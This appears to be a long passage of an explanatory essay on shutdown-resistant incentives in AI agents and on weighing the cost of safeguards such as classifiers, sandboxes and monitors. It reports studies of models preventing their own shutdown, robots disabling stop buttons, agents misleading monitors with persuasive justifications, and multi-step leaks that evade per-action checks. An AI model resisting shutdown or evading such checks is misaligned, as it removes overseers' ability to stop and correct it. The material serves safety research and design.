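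Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93 per cent approval rate for agents' permission requests. A careful person would also approve 93 per cent of requests if 93 per cent were sensible, so a high rate doesn't prove fatigue. A company could measure fatigue more directly by adding a few requests it knows to be wrong, preventing them from taking effect, and counting how many its managers approve.

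Stepping in after an agent has acted works better for programming than for travel, because a programming agent mostly edits files, which the user can restore. A card payment may take a second, so someone watching the screen can't stop it in time. The travel office could let its agent search, compare fares and draft itineraries without asking, but require approval before it buys non-refundable tickets or sends emails such as the one that told the client to expect a visit on Tuesday.

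## Does a system learn or plan differently when it can be interrupted?

A stop can change an AI system's behaviour even if it works every time. Suppose a developer trains an AI travel agent by rewarding it for each completed booking. Managers cancel some of the bookings the agent sends for approval, so bookings that skip approval earn more reward on average. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to skip approval, which gives managers fewer chances to cancel. A system that can plan ahead might also avoid a stop without such training, if it works out that being stopped would keep it from reaching its goal.

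### A robot in a doorway

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. Half the time the robot goes outside, it rains and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still needs the outside boxes more.

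Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. A gridworld, which is a small map of squares that researchers use to test learning methods, makes the difference easy to calculate:

| Start | Doorway | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The robot moves one square at a time and earns 10 points at the goal. Each move before the last reduces the value of those points by 10 per cent. The route through the doorway takes two moves and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, while the detour along the bottom row takes four and is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. But people use the doorway too, so three times out of four an operator takes control there and sends the robot back to the start.

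Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates, $Q(s,a)$, of how much it is worth to take action $a$ in square $s$. After each move, they shift the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the move, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $s'$ is the square the robot reaches. Q-learning uses the best action available from that square, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, even if the operator forced it.

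Q-learning values the doorway by the best action available there, which is stepping to the goal for 10 points, so the doorway route keeps its value of 9 however often the operator intervenes. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimate. A quarter of the robot's visits to the doorway lead to 10 points, and the rest lead back to the start, where the robot can still take the detour, so being sent back is worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. The doorway route is then worth 0.9 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6.56) = 6.68. This is less than the detour's 7.29, so the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the doorway.

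Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change to its update. When an operator interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the forced action. The doorway route's value then returns to 9 as the robot stops experimenting.

Their definition of safe interruptibility treats a stop as a temporary change in the robot's policy, not as an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one that the operator imposes, such as "go back to the start", the robot's behaviour is

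$$\theta\, I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta\, I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $I(s)$ is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption and $\theta$ is the chance that the robot then obeys. A learning method is safely interruptible if, whatever the interruptions, $\theta$ can rise to 1 on some schedule while $\pi$ still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again.

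### What safe interruptibility gives up

The robot loses reward because it learns as if it won't be interrupted again. In the gridworld, the Q-learning robot keeps trying the doorway and going back to the start, so its policy is worth 5.73 points, 21 per cent less than the detour. That loss is reasonable if the interruptions are temporary. If the doorway is permanently closed to robots, the developer should make that part of the task.

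Interruptions can also prevent exploration. If the operator stopped the robot in the doorway every time, it would never find out what lay beyond. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, the robot therefore ignores some stops early in training. On one of their schedules, with its constants set to 1, a robot that has visited a square $n$ times ignores a share $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the stops there, and makes random moves equally often. After 100 visits it ignores one stop in ten, and after 10,000 visits one in 100. Ignoring stops would be unacceptable with a person standing in the doorway, so a developer would have to do the early training in a simulator.

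The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the robot can reach each one from any other, so no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but no computer could run that agent. When a central server learns for several robots, interrupting one robot may change what the server learns for all of them, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

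Scheduled stops are a further difficulty. If the warehouse shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, a robot that learns as if nobody will interrupt it may pick up a heavy load at 1:59. The owner would want the robot to plan for the stop without resisting it. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

They also assume that the developer has chosen the right reward. An operator may stop a robot because it is about to crush something the reward leaves out, but a safely interruptible robot doesn't learn from the interruption that it was doing anything wrong.

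### Treating a stop as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that treats a stop as information. The robot aims to benefit a person but is uncertain what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to scrap a pile of boxes. Scrapping them is worth +10 if they are rubbish, which has a 60 per cent chance, and −20 if they are customers' orders, which has a 40 per cent chance. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks an overseer who never makes mistakes, she lets it scrap rubbish and stops it from scrapping orders, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

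If she errs 10 per cent of the time in each case, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. The best alternative is to switch off, so it pays to ask only while asking costs less than 4.6. In general, the robot's incentive to leave the decision to her is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\, U\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

where $U$ is the action's value to the overseer and $\pi^H(U)$ is the chance that she lets it go ahead. Deferring pays because her decision depends on $U$. A power cut that halted half of the robot's plans at random would leave it with an average of −1, which is worse than switching itself off.

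The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the boxes are rubbish | Act at once | Ask a perfect overseer | Ask one who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot does better, by its own estimate, to bypass the fallible overseer when it is more than about 95 per cent confident, and it gains nothing from even a perfect overseer when it is 100 per cent confident. This is dangerous because a robot can be certain and still be wrong.

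A robot also has no incentive to defer to an overseer who errs too often. If it is 60 per cent confident in its action, it should switch itself off rather than ask someone who errs more than 43 per cent of the time, because asking would do more harm than good on average. If it is 90 per cent confident, it should act without asking once the overseer's error rate exceeds 18 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Their own model of human error is more favourable to the overseer than a flat 10 per cent error rate, because it assumes the overseer errs less often when more is at stake.

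A designer might try to make the robot defer by exaggerating its uncertainty. Suppose the boxes are rubbish 95 per cent of the time, but the designer sets the robot's confidence at 60 per cent. The robot then asks the fallible overseer every time. If each request deducts 1 point, the robot averages 7.45 points instead of the 8.5 it would get by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced the robot's value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

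The model covers one decision, and the overseer is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could look up the boxes in the order book, it might disable the switch, check the book, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Paying the system to be indifferent

Utility indifference aims to remove a system's motive for resisting a stop, even when the system is certain of its goal. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines people who keep a finger on a detonator in case an AI misbehaves. A clever AI could take control of the detonator unless it was indifferent to the explosion. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) develop the idea for AI systems that should accept shutdown and correction.

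The method pays the system a bonus when someone presses the stop button. If $U_N$ is its measure of success in normal operation and $U_S$ is its measure after a stop, the bonus is

$$B = \max \mathbb{E}[U_N] - \max \mathbb{E}[U_S]$$

Suppose a robot's expected reward is 100 points for a day's work and 5 for shutting down tidily. A 95-point bonus for shutting down makes the two totals equal, so the robot gains nothing by preventing the shutdown.

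The main objection to indifference is that the robot also gains nothing by keeping its stop button working. If the button's cable lies across an aisle, and cutting it would gain the robot 1 point by saving a detour, the robot will cut the cable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the approach can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. One reply is that engineers can put the stop mechanism where the robot can't reach it, so indifference only has to remove the motive to attack it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prefer to make the robot uncertain about its objective, which gives it a reason to preserve the switch.

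The bonus may also give the robot an incentive to make shutdown look worse when the software calculates the bonus, because $U_S$ is subtracted. An entry on the forum LessWrong, also called *Utility indifference*, attributes this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. For example, if the robot could make shutdown look worthless during the calculation, it would get a bonus of 100 and could then shut down tidily for another 5.

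### No preference about how long a run lasts

Several theorems suggest that systems with goals will usually have a reason to interfere with a stop button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six conditions, a system that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is left alone will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

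Such theorems assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If a robot is indifferent between a short run and a long run, adding one coin to the long run makes it prefer the long one. If the robot is not indifferent but simply lacks a preference between them, adding a coin needn't create one.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training systems to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A robot trained this way prefers collecting four coins in an hour to collecting three, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run, and chooses between them at random. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such a system never gives up anything it values to make a run of one length more likely than another.

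Suppose a warehouse robot can leave its stop button alone or spend some time blocking it:

| | Boxes moved in a short run | Boxes moved in a long run | Chance of a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 40 | 50% | 25 |
| Block the button | 9 | 39 | 90% | 36 |

A robot that maximises the average number of boxes blocks the button. Thornley's robot ignores the probabilities of the two run lengths and adds together the number of boxes for each. Leaving the button alone gives 10 + 40 = 50 and blocking it gives 9 + 39 = 48, so the robot leaves it alone, acting as though it can't affect when the stop comes.

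Thorstad objects that this carries a high safety tax. In one of the gridworlds used to test the idea, a robot can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. A robot that chooses at random between the two lengths averages 3 instead of 4, a loss of 25 per cent. If the second coin were worth 100, the robot would average 51 and lose 49 per cent. With two lengths the loss can't exceed half, but with ten it could reach 90 per cent. Thorstad argues that longer runs are often better because the system can go on doing useful work.

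Thornley replies that a system can be useful without choosing how long it runs. In a real warehouse, people normally decide when the robot stops, and it still works as well as it can in the time it has. This reply is convincing if the robot can extend its run only by interfering with the people in charge, but weaker if it could legitimately ask for ten more minutes to finish a delivery.

The robot might also start other systems that lack its neutrality. A reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that the training doesn't rule this out. But exact copies would also be neutral, and the robot wouldn't give anything up to hide systems that weren't, so people would probably notice them. This is somewhat reassuring about copies, but less so about an agent that can openly hire a different company's model.

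### Training for neutrality

The training method makes repeated choices of the same length less rewarding. A robot goes through the same gridworld many times without being able to remember its earlier runs. On run $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $a$ is the number of earlier runs of the length the robot has now chosen, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. Dividing by $m$ gives the best short run and the best long run the same basic reward. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the robot has made four long runs in a row, the multiplier on the fifth run is 0.81 for another long run and 1.23 for a short one. The robot can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random.

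Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents in gridworlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds of at most 5 × 5 squares and tested them on 200 unseen ones. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its run. On the test gridworlds, the neutral agents were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The ordinary agents did better on the training gridworlds, so the randomness may have helped by preventing overfitting.

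That advantage doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because the measure leaves out the loss he describes. An agent that collects the coin worth 2 in a short run scores 100 per cent, even if it could have collected the coin worth 4 by extending the run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness.

A later version of their work reports results for two language models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then tested the models on new questions of the same kind, and on a different set in which a model could accept a lower score for each length in order to make a long run more likely:

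| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

After training, both models almost always avoided the bad runs, but how often they influenced shutdown depended on how software picked their answers. The trained Qwen model influenced shutdown on fewer than 1 per cent of the questions when the software always took the most likely answer, and on about 30 per cent when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

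In the second set, influencing shutdown always raised the expected score by design, so each refusal to do so gave up some performance. Measuring that loss in realistic tasks is left to future work. The Llama model also generalized too broadly from its training, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length of run.

### What carries over to language-model agents

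Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning doesn't cover the usual way of training language-model agents. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and those estimates need not depend on what an operator forced the agent to do. Developers often train language models with policy-search methods instead, which directly raise the probability of whatever earned a high reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

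A developer can't solve the problem just by discarding the interrupted runs. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. Suppose a travel agent tries to buy 100 tickets from an unreliable website, and a manager stops the 30 purchases that would have gone wrong. If each successful purchase earns 1 point and each stopped one earns nothing, the website averages 0.7 points, and the agent may learn to avoid either the website or the manager. If the developer discards the stopped purchases, the website averages 1 point and appears perfectly reliable.

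Stopping a language-model agent during a task usually doesn't teach it anything, because its weights normally stay fixed after release. Learning to avoid being stopped is mainly a risk when the developer trains the next version on records of interrupted runs. Within a single task, though, the agent can respond to anything it reads, including a notice that it is about to be shut down.

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, prevented the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority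 over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent.

Researchers at Google DeepMind stopped the three leading models they tested from resisting shutdown by also telling them how to allow it. The models had been told to finish the problems as well, so much of the resistance may have come from conflicting instructions. The results cover only 2025 models on one harmless task, so they do not establish a general drive for self-preservation or rule one out in later models.

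Thorstad uses this evidence to question whether the benefits of neutrality outweigh its drawbacks. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a system that would rather keep working may still stop when asked, either because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong or because it gives weight to what people want. Thornley's theorem describes a system's preferences when no one has made such a request. If training reliably teaches a model to respond to requests, the developer needn't make it neutral about everything else.

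But that depends on the training having worked, and neutrality is meant as a failsafe for when it hasn't. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train than good values because a developer can observe how long a run lasts and reward it accurately. Nobody has yet compared the two. The language models in the neutrality experiments chose among labelled answers and never operated a browser or a terminal, where an agent could find ways to avoid being stopped that weren't among those answers.

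The off-switch game also applies only loosely to language models, because they don't contain an explicit estimate of what the user values. But it gives developers a reason to check whether a system's reported confidence matches its accuracy. If an AI travel agent reports 99 per cent confidence in bookings that are right 80 per cent of the time, a rule to ask for approval only when it is unsure will let many of the wrong ones through.

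## How can a developer weigh these costs against the harm avoided?

No developer can afford every possible approval, monitor, checkpoint and round of extra training. Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent that can edit the shop's software, install it on the live site and change the customer database. On a bad day, the agent might delete orders or post customers' addresses on a public website. The shop could choose its safeguards in five steps:

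1. Name the harm, and the alternative to compare against.
2. Measure what each safeguard costs and prevents, alone and together with the others.
3. Express the benefit as expected harm avoided.
4. Discard any option that is worse than another on every count.
5. Choose among the rest by a rule agreed beforehand.

### From a named harm to a short list

A developer needs a precise definition of unsafe behaviour before counting it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rated the harm in coding sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because a deletion the user ordered isn't the agent's mistake.

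What a safeguard replaces matters as much as the harm it avoids. In auto mode, a classifier reviews Claude Code's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That is much safer than letting the agent do anything, but probably less safe than having the user read every command carefully.

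If an agent takes $N$ actions a year, a share $p$ of them are harmful, each harmful action does damage $H$ on average, and a safeguard prevents a share $r$ of that damage, then

$$\text{expected harm avoided} = N p H r$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent takes 200,000 actions a year, and that 20 of them are harmful and cost $50,000 each. The classifier stops 80 per cent of the harmful actions, and backups undo 70 per cent of the damage.

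| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Classifier | $60,000 | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| Backups | $80,000 | $300,000 | $380,000 |
| Classifier and backups | $140,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| A person approves every action | $900,000 | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |

The shop can rule out using backups alone, because the classifier costs less and leaves less harm. It can also rule out human approval, because the classifier with backups does better on both counts. The other three options form a Pareto frontier, which means that switching from one to another reduces either cost or harm but increases the other. The shop would choose the classifier with backups if it wanted to minimise the total of cost and harm, or the classifier alone if it could spend at most $100,000. If the managers choose between these rules after seeing the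 table, they may settle on whichever one favours the option they already wanted.

The table also shows why the shop has to measure safeguards in combination. Backups avoid $700,000 of harm on their own but only $140,000 once the classifier is running. The second figure depends on backups undoing 70 per cent of the damage from what the classifier misses. If the misses are mostly leaked addresses, which no backup can recall, backups might undo only 30 per cent. The total for both safeguards would then be $280,000, and the classifier alone would be the better choice.

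A coding study by Anthropic provides a measured example of such overlap. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6 per cent). If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic, which reported the figures, sells the product.

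### Points on the frontier, and moving it

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the fast one flags:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For the shop's 200,000 actions, adding the slow stage would avoid about 16,200 false alarms a year but let through about two more harmful actions, which would cost $104,000. So it is worth adding only if a false alarm costs more than about $6.40. A false alarm costs more than that if it interrupts an engineer's afternoon, but far less if it only triggers an automatic retry. The estimate is rough because Anthropic tested on only 52 real dangerous actions, and the 17 per cent figure represents about nine of them.

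Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind urge developers to measure such trade-offs in conditions as close as possible to real use, since a developer must often settle on a single design. They also want developers to improve the trade-offs themselves, typically by making a safe design perform better. Anthropic did some of this by giving the fast and slow stages the same text, so that the slow stage can reuse most of the fast stage's computation.

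Developers can sometimes improve this trade-off without further training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that alignment made models overconfident and their output less diverse. They then averaged, in different proportions, each model's weights from before and after alignment. Some blends were more accurate than both original models and recovered much of the lost calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A developer would still have to test whether a blend refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the aligned model.

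### Checking only the dangerous actions

Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that a company can reserve expensive safeguards for a small share of its AI system's actions. If 0.1 per cent of actions get a treatment that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary action, the total bill rises by only about 10 per cent. The treatment might be a long series of checks, or a different model that is slower but more transparent or more thoroughly vetted. People often object that a company that pays for expensive safeguards will lose customers to one that doesn't, but Gooen replies that this assumes the company pays for them on every action.

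Gooen suggests two ways to isolate the critical work. A company can learn to recognise it, for example by treating migrating a corporate database as more serious than migrating a test copy. It can also arrange its processes so that dangerous actions pass through a narrow point, as companies already do when they give a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request.

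How much this saves depends on the sorter that decides what to check. If a check costs $k$ times as much as an action, a share $p$ of actions are dangerous, and the sorter flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the extra cost is

$$k\,[\,p r + (1-p) f\,]$$

plus the cost of the sorter. Suppose 1 per cent of the actions are dangerous and a check costs five times as much as an action:

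| What gets checked | Extra cost | Dangerous actions left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 500% | None |
| Exactly the dangerous ones | 5% | None |
| What a sorter flags ($r$ = 95%, $f$ = 2%) | 15% | 5% |

In 10,000 actions, this sorter flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the spending on checks goes to harmless actions. Checking only the flagged actions still costs far less than checking all 10,000.

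False alarms matter more when danger is rarer and the check costs more. With Gooen's figures, the same sorter would flag about 209 of 10,000 actions, of which fewer than ten are dangerous. If each check costs 100 times as much as an ordinary action, the extra cost is 209 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if there were no false alarms. To keep the extra cost to 15 per cent, the company would need a sorter that flags only one harmless action in 2,000. Gooen's argument therefore holds for very expensive checks only if the company has an extremely precise sorter or can confine the danger by design.

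Confining the danger by design seems to work for coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. If each review cost five times as much as an action, reviewing 7.2 per cent of actions would add 36 per cent to their total cost.

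The assumption that about 1 per cent of actions are dangerous is plausible but unproven. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled tool calls by agents running on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. But a model made those judgments, and an irreversible action, such as sending a customer an ordinary email, isn't necessarily dangerous.

The share of dangerous actions that a sorter catches also varies with the test. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder test of Anthropic's system that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81 per cent. Some of these were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't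 check, but it also missed 70 per cent of the overreaching actions it did review. A company whose staff give vague instructions should expect results between these tests and Anthropic's own.

### Danger spread over several steps

A sorter that classifies each action separately can miss a harm made up of ordinary steps. The shop's agent might export the customer table to test a report, compress the file to save space, and upload it to a file-sharing site for a colleague to look at. Exporting and compressing are routine, and the upload looks harmless without information about what is in the file.

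Anthropic's classifier partly allows for this. It treats a chain of linked commands as a single action, and if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program. It also reads the earlier tool calls, but not their results, so it can't always determine where the agent got something. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in the user. This limits an agent that keeps trying different routes after being blocked, but it doesn't stop an agent if the classifier allows each step.

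The shop could mark the customer table as confidential, have its software copy the mark to every file made from the table, and block marked files from leaving the company. The resource-intensive check is then needed only at the upload. This works for leaks because the data has to leave the company at some point.

Other harms build up gradually. If an agent slightly weakens one software test a day for three months, no single change is worth stopping, but the company ends up with no working tests. To catch this, someone has to compare the code with last month's version, which means reading a lot of harmless work. Gooen accepts that the burden of safety measures can't be confined to a few tasks if risk is spread widely, but doesn't expect that to be the usual case.

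### How far safety and capability overlap inside a model

Sorting reduces the cost of checks, but not what a model loses in training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric theory of that loss. Young treats a model's activations as a point in a space with many dimensions, and assumes that moving in one direction makes the model safer and moving in another makes it better at some task. Training can move the model only a limited distance $B$, because of the penalty for departing from the reference model. If the angle between the two directions is $\alpha$, the most safety $\Delta_S$ that the developer can gain for a given change in capability $\Delta_C$ is

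$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

At 90 degrees, the directions are independent, and the developer can gain the full amount $B$ of safety without changing capability. At 120 degrees, they partly oppose each other. Maximising safety gains $B$ but loses $0.5B$ of capability, while holding capability fixed avoids that loss and still gains $0.87B$ of safety, 13 per cent less than the maximum. At 180 degrees, any gain in safety causes an equal loss of capability.

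Young defines the tax rate $\tau$ as the squared overlap between the safety direction and the capabilities. For a single capability, this is $\cos^2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions. The safety available without losing capability is then $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Squaring removes the sign, so angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a tax rate of 0.25, although safety and capability rise together at 60 degrees. By the formula, the hard case, where a gain in safety reduces capability almost one for one, is near 180 degrees. Young places it near zero, where the two actually improve together. A high tax rate shows only that safety and capability are linked, so the developer also has to check the sign of the overlap to find out whether making the system safer raises or lowers its capability.

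Part of the overlap comes from crowding. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it can't keep them all at right angles. If there are $m'$ capabilities unrelated to safety and $d$ dimensions, and the unrelated directions are random, then approximately

$$\tau = \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

With 40 such capabilities, crowding adds 0.04 to the tax rate at 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 at 4,000. If the model acquires new capabilities as fast as it gains dimensions, the amount crowding adds doesn't shrink.

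The other part of the tax, $\tau_0$, comes from the tasks themselves and stays the same at any model size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which, like manipulation, requires judging what readers believe, choosing an emotional frame and anticipating objections. A larger model would still use the same skills for both. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models. The tax came from crowding if it falls as the models grow, but if it levels off, what remains comes from the task.

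The theory rests on strong assumptions:

- The model represents safety and capability as straight directions.
- Training moves the model only a short way from where it started.
- The developer already knows which direction is the safe one.
- Average behaviour is what matters, not the worst that an attacker could provoke.

Young reports no new experiments, and says that the earlier findings that fit the theory would also fit many similar theories. At least one result doesn't fit it, because some of Hu and colleagues' blends of two models were more accurate than either model, which would be impossible if capability changed in a straight line.

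Other evidence is mixed. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports safety training with no alignment tax, in line with Young's case of independent directions. On 300 ordinary prompts, the model's activations before and after training almost coincided, but the comparison reduced them to two dimensions and could have hidden changes in the rest. In *Skin-Deep* (2026), a known refusal direction lay within 20 degrees of a five-dimensional space associated with safety in five of eight models, so a single direction may not be enough to describe safety in the other three. *aiXamine* (2026) found that the balance between a model's safety and usefulness depended more on the post-training method than on size alone, so a developer shouldn't count on a bigger model to remove the tax. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one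 must reduce the other.

### Safeguards that replace or need one another

The easier an action is to reverse, the less a developer needs to predict whether it will go well. Suppose one in 50 of an AI agent's changes to a shop's website breaks the checkout page. If the shop can restore the old version in two minutes and loses $200 in sales, the average loss is $4 per change, so a $10 review of each change would cost more than it saves, even if it caught every failure. If the failure permanently destroys $20,000 worth of records, the average loss is $400 per change, and a $10 review pays for itself if it prevents one in 40 of these failures.

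Rollback depends on somebody noticing the fault, and a monitor is useful only if somebody can act on its alarm. If a monitor detects 90 per cent of leaks but the shop can stop only one in ten of those in time, it prevents 9 per cent of all leaks. Perfect detection would raise that to 10 per cent, while letting the existing monitor freeze uploads, so that half the detected leaks are stopped in time, would raise it to 45 per cent. A shop in this position should therefore spend its next dollar on stopping leaks rather than on detecting more of them.

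Readable plans can make approval quicker and more careful. An engineer reads one page that lists which tables the agent will change, in what order, and how to restore them, instead of answering 30 prompts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of its single permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about design rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Approving a plan protects the shop only if the agent follows it, so a program should compare each action with the plan and ask again when they differ.

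An agent's explanations can help a person but mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its classifier reads the transcript, because the agent might write a persuasive justification for a bad action. When the company left the messages and tool results in, the classifier did worse on the test for overreaching actions.

The balance between the properties also shifts as agents improve. Shah and colleagues point out that today's agents need frequent contact with the user because they are unreliable. Once agents make fewer mistakes, users will want fewer interruptions, and safety alone will have to justify each request for approval. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting agents to well-defined tasks with limited resources. They argue that this gives up little, because most of the work people want from AI needs expertise more than autonomy.

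### Three products

For a fiction-writing tool, the main harm is text that works outside the story, such as a usable recipe for a poison. Only help beyond what the user could find with a search engine counts toward that harm. Writers read each draft before anyone else does, so they can easily discard most bad output, and the company gains nothing from being able to predict plots.

Suppose writers send a million requests a month, 50 of which would produce working instructions. A rule that refuses every request mentioning poison or weapons stops 40 of them and blocks 30,000 harmless scenes. A monitor that reads the finished text stops 45 and blocks only 1,000 harmless scenes, but costs $5,000 a month more. Neither option is better on every measure, because the rule is cheaper to run. But the monitor is worth the extra money if each harmless scene is worth more than about 17 cents, even before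 counting the extra harm it prevents. Murder scenes hardly ever need to specify a dose, which makes it easier for the monitor to tell them from working instructions.

Con artists and cult leaders are harder, because their dialogue has to persuade. If Young is right about persuasion, training the model to be less manipulative will make these characters less convincing at any model size. The company should have editors read a hundred stories at a time to measure both that loss and the loss of variety from post-training. A reasonable rule would be to consider only the options that stop at least 90 per cent of the working instructions, and keep the one that loses the fewest good stories.

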